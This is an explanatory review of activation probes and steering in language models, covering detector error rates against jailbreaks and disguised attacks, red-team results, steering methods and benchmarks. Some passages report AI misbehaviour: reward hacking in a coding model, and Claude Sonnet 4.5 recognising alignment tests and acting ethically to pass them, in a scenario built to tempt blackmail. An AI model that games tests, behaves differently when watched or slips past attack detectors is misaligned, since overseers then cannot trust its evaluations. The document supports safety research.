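| Error | Plain average | 10-token windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary requests wrongly flagged** | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
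| **Harmless security questions wrongly flagged** | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| **Long harmless inputs wrongly flagged** | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks in long inputs missed** | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| **Attacks spread over several turns missed** | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| **Known jailbreaks missed** | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| **Attacks rewritten as stories missed** | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

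The 10-token design was trained only on short prompts. Another detector, trained on long prompts, missed just 1.34 percent of the long attacks, but its training took 22 times as much compute.

To compare the systems overall, the researchers combined all the error rates into a weighted average, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The 10-token detector's error was 2.64 percent, compared with 2.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's text describes one of the other detectors as better than all the language models, but its table gives both Gemini models lower errors than any detector. Because missed attacks count for less, a detector can have a low overall error and still miss many attacks of one kind, such as the 42 percent missed among attacks rewritten as stories.

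The detectors' main advantage was that they cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. But a false positive rate of 0.7 percent would produce about 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests. The researchers therefore tested a cascade, in which the detector decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlapped, so the cost saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

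This work informed the detectors that Google deployed, but the figures come from test sets and don't measure the error rates of the finished product. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who keep adapting to the defence.

### Anthropic's combined system

The detector in Anthropic's system reads the activations at every layer while the model writes. It adds almost no computation because the model already computes those activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, such a detector would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

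Each training conversation had one label, although a harmful conversation can begin innocently. Standard training would have penalised the detector for giving that innocent opening a low score. The researchers instead averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and gave the highest averages the most weight in training. If three averages in a harmful conversation are −3, −3 and 4, the 4 receives 99.8 percent of the weight, so the detector can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

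In tests on recorded attacks, the detector was nearly as good as a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which resemble the requests for help with weapons that such a system is meant to block.

When the detector flags a conversation, the full system passes it to the text classifier and computes a final score, weighted 55 percent to the detector and 45 percent to the classifier. In the month-long trial on real traffic, which ran in the background without blocking anything, the detector passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic. The system used about one-fortieth as much computation as a single text classifier that read every conversation in full.

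Testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. In about 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack succeeded on all eight. The older text filters had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. That is nearly four times as many per attempt, but the comparison is very uncertain because the newer system's rate is based on a single weakness.

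The system's refusal rate in the month-long trial, 0.05 percent, does not show how many refusals were correct. Out of a million queries, the detector would pass about 55,000 to the classifier, and the system would refuse about 500. If only 10 of the million were harmful, at least 98 percent of those refusals would be mistakes. People would have to review a sample of the refused queries to estimate the share that were correctly refused, and a sample of the allowed queries to estimate how many harmful ones the system misses.

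## Steering a running model

Because steering leaves a model's weights alone, a developer can adjust it from one token to the next or switch it off.

### The basic operations

The examples below use the activation h = (3, 4) and the concept vector for "formal" from the earlier example, v = (1, 0). Since v has length 1, the reading is h · v = 3. Each operation changes this reading and leaves the second entry of h unchanged.

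| Operation | Formula | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Addition, strength 2** | h + 2v | (5, 4) | Shift every activation by the same amount |
| **Ablation** | h − (h · v)v | (0, 4) | Remove the concept |
| **Fixed value of 10** | h + (10 − h · v)v | (10, 4) | Hold the concept at a chosen level |
| **Cap of 2** | h − max(0, h · v − 2)v | (2, 4) | Limit the concept |
| **Floor of 5** | h + max(0, 5 − h · v)v | (5, 4) | Guarantee a minimum of the concept |
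| **Conditional addition** | h + 2g(h)v | (5, 4) if the detector fires, otherwise (3, 4) | Steer only where needed |

Addition applies the same change regardless of how much of the concept is already present. A negative strength weakens the concept. For example, a strength of −2 turns (3, 4) into (1, 4). *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used one vector with positive and negative strengths to make a model more likely or less likely to call an external tool.

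Ablation sets the reading to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If ordinary text has an average reading of 1, ablation makes the activation less formal than average.

In its Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, Anthropic held a sparse autoencoder feature at a fixed value c. If the feature has direction d and current strength z, this changes the model's activation vector from h to h + (c − z)d.

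A cap leaves an activation unchanged if it is already below the threshold, so a cap of 2 leaves (1, 4) as it is. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) capped a direction for reward hacking in a model that was writing code. They had noticed that readings became volatile shortly before a hack, which suits an operation that changes only the peaks. Capping reduced the share of impossible tasks that the model hacked from 27 percent to 3 percent or less, though written instructions alone reduced it to 2 percent.

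A floor raises activations that have fallen too low along a direction. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies one to the direction for the model's usual assistant character, though it calls the method "activation capping."

### Steering only when a detector fires

In conditional steering, the gate g(h) determines how much of the vector to add. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a method called CAST, which uses a condition vector to recognise a situation and a behaviour vector to change the model's behaviour. CAST adds the behaviour vector when the cosine between the activation and the condition vector exceeds a threshold. The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

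Suppose the condition vector is (0, 1) and the threshold is 0.7. The activation (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.8 with the condition vector, so CAST adds 2v and produces (5, 4). The activation (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.6, which is below the threshold, so CAST leaves it unchanged. Another method, DSAS, multiplies the added vector by a detector's score between 0 and 1. With a score of 0.5, DSAS would add v instead of 2v to (3, 4), giving (4, 4).

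Both methods still change every entry for which the vector has a value. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for each entry. It skips entries whose values don't reliably separate the two groups of labelled examples, and changes the rest only when their current value fits the group being steered away from better than the other group. If an entry averages 4 in toxic text and 1 in other text, with the same spread in both, the method changes a value of 3 but leaves a value of 2 alone. On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52 percent of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52 percent with DSAS alone, and 0.48 percent with DSAS plus these checks. The comparison allowed both methods the same loss of general ability.

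The method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also weakens or switches off steering for prompts unlike the contrast set. This avoids damaging answers the vector wasn't designed for, but it leaves the model uncontrolled on those prompts.

### Choosing layers and token positions

Steering at an early layer leaves more layers that can use the change or cancel it. Steering near the end affects the next word more directly. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40, which leaves half the network to act on the change.

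Steering one layer is not always enough. *The Assistant Axis* reports that its floor had useful effects only when applied at several layers at once. The best settings covered 8 of 64 layers in one model and 16 of 80 in another, all in the middle or later part of the network. Beaglehole and colleagues normally steered every layer but left out the last five in some tests.

Vectors added at several layers can accumulate in the residual stream. Adding a vector with strength 0.5 at each of 30 layers could contribute a total strength of 15 if the vectors all pointed the same way and no layer removed any of what was added. A strength that works at one layer may therefore be far too high when applied at every layer.

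The developer also has to choose which tokens to steer. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), steering starts only when the model begins to write. *Therefore I am. I Think* also steers while the model reads the prompt, which can change how it represents the request. Meek and colleagues steered every token of the model's written reasoning.

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these choices for its method, which represents a concept as a subspace. It measured how often a steered answer scored higher on the concept than an unsteered one. Steering at every generation step instead of once raised the median rate by 6 percentage points. Steering all tokens instead of only the last one made less difference, about 2 to 4 points.

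### Choosing the strength

The same strength turns a long activation less than a short one pointing the same way. The activation (3, 4) has length 5 and a cosine of 0.60 with v. Adding 2v gives (5, 4), which is longer, at 6.40, and closer to the concept's direction, with a cosine of 0.78. Adding 2v to (30, 40), which points the same way as (3, 4), raises the cosine only from 0.60 to 0.62.

The effect of a given steering strength also depends on the length of the concept vector. *Therefore I am. I Think* used strengths of 4, 8 and 12 with the difference between two averages, without rescaling it. In one set of tests, Beaglehole and colleagues tried strengths from 0.3 to 0.8 with vectors of length 1 at nearly every layer. The two ranges can't be compared directly because the vectors are scaled differently.

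Developers usually find a strength by trial:

1. Run the test prompts with a strength of 0 as a control.
2. Repeat them at increasing strengths, and with a negative sign if the aim is to weaken the concept.
3. Score each answer for the concept and for general quality.
4. Choose a strength, then test it on new prompts.

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the model always picks its most probable next token, so random sampling cannot explain a difference between two steering strengths. *Where Steering Signals Come From* reports the best accuracy over all the layers and strengths it tried, and treats this as a vector's potential. The best result from a large search is partly luck, so a developer who fixed the settings in advance might do worse.

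A developer can choose the threshold for a cap or floor from recorded readings. *The Assistant Axis* uses the 25th percentile of readings from a mixture of ordinary and role-play answers, which is close to the average reading for ordinary assistant answers. A threshold chosen for one task may not work for another. Meek and colleagues found that the readings had a different distribution when they applied their coding vectors to questions in ordinary language, and they set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new thresholds.

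Some concepts allow fine adjustment. Beaglehole and colleagues learned a vector from Amazon appliance reviews rated from 1 to 5, then had two models review 100 invented items. By varying the steering strength, they could produce moderately positive and moderately negative reviews as well as extreme ones.

### Too little and too much

With too little steering, the answers look the same as before, or the concept appears in only some of them. Higher strengths can have effects that nobody asked for. *The Assistant Axis* gives an example in which Qwen 3 32B had instructions to act as a debugger and a user asked its name:

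| Steering away from the assistant character | Answer |
|---|---|
| **None** | Qwen, a large language model |
| **Some** | Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience |
| **More** | C-17, a coder who prays to "the god of the code" |

At the extreme, two other models wrote mystical, poetic prose. In other experiments, too much steering made models write repetitive nonsense until they reached their length limit. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues therefore treated a setting as a failure if its answers were on average more than twice as long as unsteered ones. This warning sign is easy to measure, but it misses short nonsense.

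A steered model can also give fluent but wrong answers. Beaglehole and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to interpret "Newton" as the American football player Cam Newton. With a vector from principal components analysis, the model wrote that Newton had won basketball championships with the Los Angeles Lakers. The vector had moved the answer towards sport in general, and changing the steering strength would not necessarily have fixed the error.

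A second direction can help keep the text readable. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sets a minimum cosine similarity between each steered activation and a direction for coherent English. When steering pushes the similarity below this minimum, the method pulls the activation back.

### Combining concepts

The simplest way to steer several concepts is to add their vectors, each with its own strength:

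h + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂

Beaglehole and colleagues used such sums to make a model write dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. They note that earlier studies had failed to steer with combined vectors at a single layer.

Overlapping vectors make the result harder to control. Suppose a developer wants to raise the reading for "formal" by 2 and the reading for "French" by 1. As before, the vectors are (1, 0) for "formal" and (0.6, 0.8) for "French", so the activation (3, 4) has readings of 3 and 5. Using the strengths 2 and 1 gives

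(3, 4) + 2(1, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (5.6, 4.8)

The readings are now 5.6 and 7.2, increases of 2.6 and 2.2. To get the intended increases, the developer has to solve two equations:

s₁ + 0.6s₂ = 2
0.6s₁ + s₂ = 1

The solution is s₁ = 2.19 and s₂ = −0.31. The developer has to subtract some of the French vector to make the text slightly more French, because the formal vector already adds more French than intended. With dozens of concepts, small errors in the vectors could make such corrections unreliable. The equations also control the readings at only one layer, and later layers may still combine the concepts in unexpected ways.

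### Separating angle from length

Even for a single concept, adding a vector relies on several assumptions about how the model stores that concept. Researchers in 2026 questioned these assumptions and proposed other ways to steer.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied the two effects that addition mixes together. Some earlier methods avoided changing the length by rotating the activation towards the concept vector, on the assumption that only the angle carries the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva's version has separate settings for angle and length:

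new activation = β × ‖h‖ × (γv + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here ‖h‖ is the original length, γ is the desired cosine with v, and β multiplies the length. The vector u has length 1 and gives the direction of the part of h at right angles to v. In the example, u is (0, 1). There are several ways to reach a cosine of 0.8:

| Method | New activation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| **Rotation, same length (β = 1)** | (4, 3) | 5 |
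| **Rotation, 20 percent longer (β = 1.2)** | (4.8, 3.6) | 6 |
| **Addition, strength 2.33** | (5.33, 4) | 6.67 |

Keeping the length at 5 reduces the second entry from 4 to 3. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strong rotation leaves less room for the other information the model needs to write well.

Researchers tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Detectors worked about as well when all activations were scaled to the same length, while detectors given only the length did little better than chance. For these concepts, the information is therefore mostly in the angle of the activations.

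The length of the activations still affected text quality. At a target cosine of 0.7, making the activations 20 percent longer reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Concept scores changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths tested. But rescaling the activations to their original length after ordinary addition made little difference, so keeping the original length does not reliably prevent damage. All the tests steered at a single layer, and the study gives no rule for choosing the length in a new model.

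### Why one vector acts differently on different inputs

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why the same vector can work on one prompt and fail on another. They start with the ideal change for a particular prompt, which is the difference between the prompt's current activation and one that leads to a fluent answer expressing the concept. The direction of this change is the axis of an imaginary cylinder.

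A developer's vector is an average over many examples, so it usually points somewhat away from the ideal direction for any one prompt. Suppose that direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the developer's vector is (1, 0). The vector has a component of length 0.8 along the ideal direction and a perpendicular component of (0.36, −0.48), with length 0.6. The perpendicular component may strengthen the target concept or competing concepts.

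A real model has many sideways directions, which Gao and colleagues summarise as a plane at right angles to the axis, divided into sectors. A sideways push makes the concept appear sooner in some sectors and delays or suppresses it in others. Knowing the axis is enough to measure the size of the push, but not to tell which sectors help. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis.

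The researchers looked for this structure by optimising vectors for individual prompts and mapping the activations around them. In the example they describe in detail, the sideways directions that helped changed little as the steering became stronger.

They also tested vectors for 100 concepts on two models. For each prompt, they gradually removed the sideways part of the vector. Both the concept and broken output then appeared only at higher strengths. This fits the theory, but removing part of a vector also shortens it, which alone could delay both effects.

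Another test compared pairs of prompts whose ideal changes were similar. If the axis determined the helpful sectors, such prompts should have needed similar strengths. The correlation was −0.034, close to zero. This fits the prediction that sectors are unpredictable, though noisy measurements could also produce it.

If the account is right, a better average vector will not remove all the failures. A developer could estimate how often a vector works across many prompts but not predict whether it will work on the next one. That would be a serious limitation when control must hold in every conversation.

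### Concepts as subspaces

A single vector may also be too narrow for a concept such as sentiment, which people express through word choice, grammar and tone. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues represent it with a conceptor, a table of numbers that keeps many directions to different degrees. They compute the average outer product R of the activations for the concept's examples, and then

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

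where I is the identity matrix and α controls how much the conceptor keeps. Along each main direction of R, it keeps the share σ / (σ + α⁻²), where σ is the average squared reading in the examples.

Suppose σ is 9 along the first entry and 1 along the second, and α is 1. The conceptor keeps 0.9 of the first entry and 0.5 of the second, turning (3, 4) into (2.7, 2). The activation's cosine with (1, 0) rises from 0.60 to 0.80, although nothing is added, because the second entry shrinks more than the first. Developers can also mix the result with the original activation. An equal mixture gives (2.85, 3).

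Conceptors come with rules for combining concepts:

- NOT A is I − C. If C keeps all of the first entry and none of the second, NOT turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), the same result as ablation.
- A AND B is (C_A⁻¹ + C_B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹, which mainly keeps directions that both concepts use. If one keeps 0.9 of a direction and the other 0.5, AND keeps 0.47.
- A OR B keeps directions that either concept uses. In the same example, it keeps 0.91.

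The researchers built conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression from 100 pairs of sentences each. In a small Gemma model given 500 new prompts, the answer steered by the sentiment conceptor scored higher than the unsteered one 68 percent of the time, against 56 percent for two methods based on addition. For political leaning, the figures were 53 and 50 percent. In an earlier comparison, the mixed version produced overlong, broken output in 13 percent of settings, against 30 and 58 percent for the two addition methods. Using the conceptor's output without mixing was more effective but produced such output in 38 percent of settings.

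Steering can also combine concepts. Steering towards abortion and away from LGBTQ rights raised the probability of answers about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of answers about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22. Combining concepts with AND was less useful for politics and sentiment, which share few directions.

These conceptors are limited as a way to control behaviour because each was built from both ends of a concept. One built from positive and negative sentences together, for example, steers towards emotional language without favouring either end. A conceptor built the same way from honest and dishonest answers would not steer the model towards either kind. The researchers also changed the difference-in-means method to steer without favouring either end, so the comparison does not test its usual form.

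The conceptors may also be too broad. On the Gemma models, they kept the equivalent of about 197 directions, and 200 sentences can span at most 200 directions, so they probably retained much of what the sentences had in common besides the concept.

### Steering along curved paths

Models represent some concepts along curves. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* gives the example of the days of the week, which Llama-3.1-8B arranges roughly in a circle. Steering in a straight line from one day to another cuts across the circle, through a region the model doesn't normally use. The curve or curved surface on which the normal activations lie is called a manifold in this context.

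Imagine the months on a circle of radius 5, with January at (3, 4) and July opposite at (−3, −4). Halfway along the straight line is (0, 0), which is equally far from every month. Halfway around the circle is (4, −3), the position of April. The two paths are

straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁
curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1. The straight path mixes the activations h₀ and h₁ themselves. The curved path mixes their positions along the curve, u₀ and u₁, and the function s turns each position back into an activation.

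*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared steering along curved and straight paths for weekdays, months, letters and ages. The researchers fitted a curve through the average activation for each value, then steered through 50 points along each path. Along the curve for weekdays, probability moved from one day to the next in order, while along the straight line it jumped between days that were not neighbours, and words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single day. By the researchers' measure, the curved paths kept the model's output probabilities about 2.8 times closer to its normal ones.

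The method requires examples at known points along the curve. Dates and ages have an obvious order, but a developer would first have to define a scale for honesty or sycophancy. The model also may not represent either trait as a curve.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question what the space between the days represents. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered the same model at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days, more like seven separate states than a continuous circle.

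They also tested whether the gaps between days represent time of day. Moving an activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation mostly moved inwards from one of the days instead of along the curve between them.

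Steering from Monday to Thursday along the curve may still work better than steering in a straight line, but stopping halfway between Monday and Tuesday does not make the model represent a time between them, such as Monday evening. Weekdays are separate values, so concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, may behave differently.

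## Judging whether steering worked

Steering can change a concept as intended and still leave the developer with a worse model. Suppose a developer steers a chatbot away from sycophancy, and a user asks it to review a business plan with unrealistic sales figures. The developer needs to check at least five things:

| What to measure | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| **The concept** | The review criticises the sales figures | The review still praises the plan |
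| **The request** | The answer is a useful review of this plan | The answer is a list of general complaints about business |
| **Other abilities** | The model can still add up the costs | Its arithmetic gets worse |
| **Other behaviours** | The model stays as polite and honest as before | It insults the user or condemns good plans too |
| **Variation between inputs** | Nearly every review improves | Reviews improve on average, but some become more flattering |

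All five checks require answers from the same model without steering, for comparison. It also helps to compare steering with a written instruction, such as "be candid", which may achieve the same result more easily. Comparing it with a random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the activations in any direction. Many studies include only some of these checks, which is one reason their results seem to conflict.

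### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in each model. They took the concepts from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, so many are narrow subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, or kinds of wording rather than traits such as honesty.

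For each concept, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 answers that expressed it. The counterexamples were 72 answers that the Gemma model gave to general instructions. The two groups therefore came from different models as well as differing in concept, and this confound may have weakened some of the vectors.

Each method then steered the model at one layer while it answered ten general instructions. The researchers tried 14 strengths, and a language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

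score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge scores 0 if it ignores the instruction. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength that did best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

For the prompting comparison, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept, and the researchers placed it before each instruction. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on the 72 answers that expressed the concept. The average scores were:

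| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| **LoReFT (trained edits to activations)** | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| **Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only)** | 0.637 | 0.714 | not tested | not tested |
| **LoRA (small trained additions to the weights)** | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| **ReFT-r1** | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
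| **Difference in means** | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| **Sparse autoencoder features** | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| **Principal components analysis** | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| **Logistic regression** | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Prompting does not use a layer. Its scores differ between columns because each layer has its own list of concepts.

Prompting had the highest average score, but it was only 0.894 out of 2. The only steering vector that came close was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced. It trains one vector both to detect the concept and to make example answers that express it more likely. On the larger model, even ReFT-r1's score was less than 60 percent of prompting's. Logistic regression was among the best methods in the benchmark's separate detection test but among the worst for steering, which fits the earlier point that a direction that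 detects a concept well may steer the model poorly.

Every steering method made answers follow the instruction less well as its strength increased. At the earlier layers, the concept rating rose with strength and then fell. At the later layers, it mostly kept rising while the answers became less relevant.

If anything, the comparison favoured steering, because the researchers tuned its strength for each concept but gave prompting and fine-tuning only one attempt per instruction. The sparse autoencoder scores may partly reflect poor feature descriptions. AxBench omits two of the five checks, those for other abilities and other behaviours. It also doesn't test whether a user can persuade the model to ignore the prompt. Wu and colleagues mention jailbreaks as a weakness of prompting and fine-tuning, but their benchmark doesn't measure whether steering resists them better.

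A smaller test included a much larger model. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared methods on 10 steering goals, with 30 prompts for each, in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Plain written instructions did best overall. Used alone, Goodfire's automatic steering tool reduced coherence by about 0.6 points on the study's rating scale and changed the target behaviour too little. It did better when combined with a written instruction.

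### The 512-concept tests

Beaglehole and colleagues got more encouraging results with their 512 concepts, which include a fear of buttons, detached amusement and the persona of Ada Lovelace, according to MIT News. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), a version of the *Science* study, reports that newer and larger models were easier to steer and that steering could improve some abilities beyond what standard prompting achieved. Steering improved the translation of Python code into C++, for example, according to UC San Diego.

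The follow-up by Davarmanesh and colleagues nearly doubled the average score on Llama-3.1-8B. It did so with two changes described earlier, which were choosing tokens by attention and replacing yes-or-no labels with graded ones:

| Concepts | Original fixed token | Token chosen by attention | Attention and graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fears** | 10.3% | 72.7% | 91.5% |
| **Favourite places** | 20.0% | 77.9% | 95.6% |
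| **Personas** | 62.5% | 62.7% | 93.6% |
| **Fields of expertise** | 54.7% | 78.6% | 96.5% |
| **Moods** | 99.0% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| **Average** | 49.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |

Moods were already easy to steer, so nearly all the improvement came from the other four groups.

Graded labels helped less consistently on larger models. They raised the average score from 74.7 to 83.0 percent on Llama-3.3-70B but lowered it from 83.0 to 72.5 percent on the older Llama-3.1-70B. With three times as many training examples, the two models scored 85.9 and 84.3 percent respectively with graded labels. The 8-billion-parameter model still had the highest score of the three, which does not fit the finding that larger models are more steerable. But Davarmanesh and colleagues set a separate range of steering strengths for each model, which could explain part of the difference.

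The researchers asked five questions for each concept and limited the answers to 20 words. One question was what form a fear would take if it visited the model in its sleep. When they steered towards a fear of mushrooms, the model described a mushroom with a wavy cap. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the concept, and the researchers counted a question as a success if the answer at any tested strength did. The 94.8 percent is the average share of successful questions. If every concept had worked on four of its five questions, the score would have been 80 percent even though no concept worked on all five.

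### Why the two tests disagree

AxBench and the 512-concept tests measure different things:

| | AxBench | 512-concept tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Concepts** | Mostly narrow subjects and kinds of wording | Fears, places, personas, expertise and moods |
| **Requests** | General instructions, often unrelated to the concept | Questions that invite the concept |
| **Answers** | Up to 128 tokens | Up to 20 words |
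| **Score** | Concept, relevance and fluency together | A single yes or no for the concept |
| **Strength** | One per concept, tested on new instructions | The best for each question |
| **Steered layers** | One | Nearly all |

A steering method's score can depend heavily on how the strength is chosen. Suppose a low strength works only on the first two of five questions, a medium strength only on the third, and a high strength only on the last two. Taking the best answer to each question gives a score of 100 percent, but a developer who has to choose one strength in advance gets 40 percent at most.

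Taking the best of several answers also makes a lucky match more likely. If each answer had a 10 percent chance of matching the concept by luck, at least one of ten independent answers would match 65 percent of the time. But luck cannot explain most of the results for fears, because the original method scored only 10.3 percent on them with six strengths to choose from. Davarmanesh and colleagues also retested the ordinary labels with the wider range of strengths used for graded labels. The average hardly changed, so the larger number of attempts does not explain the benefit of graded labels.

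The 512-concept tests show that a vector can bring out a concept at some strength when the question suits that concept. AxBench comes closer to what long-term control requires, because it uses a fixed strength on new requests and penalises answers that stop being useful. But its low scores are for particular methods that steer one layer of small models, and it did not test a Recursive Feature Machine. Scoring the newer vectors by AxBench's rules, with a written instruction for comparison, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods and how much from the tests.

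The AxBench results are compatible with the claim that steering can outperform prompting on some tasks. A simple instruction can get a model to mention a bridge, but there may be no equally simple one that makes it better at translating code.

### Predicting which vectors will work

An average score can hide prompts on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. In 2024, Tan and colleagues introduced a measure called steerability that can be calculated for each prompt. They gave a model questions with two possible answers and recorded how strongly it preferred the intended one at different steering strengths. Steerability is the slope of the line through these points. If raising the strength by 1 increases the preference by 3 on one prompt and reduces it by 1 on another, the average slope is 1, even though steering made the intended answer less preferred on the second prompt.

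Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) summarize that work's main findings in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. The effectiveness of steering varied greatly between concepts and could drop when the prompts changed in reasonable ways. The examples used to build a vector often explained its success better than the choice of model did.

Bhattarai and Alhanai then asked whether a developer could predict steerability from those examples. Their best predictor compares the distance between the two groups of activations with the spread inside each group:

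separation = ‖v‖² / (s₁ + s₀)

Here v is the difference between the group averages, and s₁ and s₀ are the average squared distances of the examples from their own group's average. In the earlier example, the harmful requests were at (3, 1) and (5, 3) and the harmless ones at (1, 1) and (1, 3). So v is (3, 0), with a squared length of 9, s₁ is 2 and s₀ is 1, and the separation is 9 / (2 + 1) = 3. If every example were twice as far from its group's average, s₁ and s₀ would be 8 and 4, and the separation would fall to 0.75.

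Across six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, the correlation between separation and steerability was 0.76. It was still 0.74 after the researchers controlled for differences between datasets or between layers. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58 percent of the variation in steerability. That is enough to help a developer discard weak vectors before testing, but many vectors will still steer better or worse than their separation predicts.

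To find out why separation matters, the researchers built artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. Separation correlated strongly (0.91) with how closely the calculated vector matched that direction. The number of other active concepts mattered much less, and the overlap between concepts hardly mattered.

However, a confound can also raise the separation. When the harmful requests in the earlier example were also longer, the difference in means became (3, 3), with a squared length of 18, and the spreads stayed the same. The separation therefore doubled to 6, even though half of the vector's squared length came from text length. High separation suggests that a vector will change something consistently, but the developer still has to check that it changes the intended concept.

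The study covers only multiple-choice questions and vectors made by difference in means. It does not test whether steered answers in ordinary text stay fluent, or show that increasing the separation would improve steering.

### Effects on other behaviours

A vector that reliably changes the intended concept may also change others. *SteeringControl* (2025) tests for this by applying five popular steering methods to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and measuring other behaviours, including sycophancy and commonsense morality. The results depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour, and some combinations had severe side effects.

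Checking whether two concept vectors overlap is not enough to rule out such effects. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the model almost never showed either habit. The researchers then steered it towards one habit of each character and measured the other:

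| Character | Steered towards | Unintended behaviour | Highest rate | Highest rate after removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ducky** | Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |
| **Quanquer** | Interest in quantum mechanics | Aiming to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| **Acaciawl** | Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |

For the last column, the researchers removed the part of the steering vector that lay along the vector for the unintended behaviour. The behaviour still appeared, so later layers must have linked the two habits in some other way. Steering the original model, which had not been trained on these documents, did not produce the unintended behaviours.

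These rates are the highest across many layers and steering strengths, and the effect appeared only at some settings. Hahm and colleagues tested each behaviour with ten questions. They also created the links deliberately, so their results do not show how common such links are in ordinary models. When they prompted the model to show the first habit instead of steering it, the model still showed the second in 45 to 56 percent of answers.

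A developer therefore has to test behaviours that seem unrelated to the concept, and no list of tests can cover them all. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, so the developer needs to repeat safety tests even when the steering has a harmless purpose.

### Steering during safety tests

Developers can also use steering to find out why a model behaves well. In 2025 Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

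Anthropic found possible signs of this inside the model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail.

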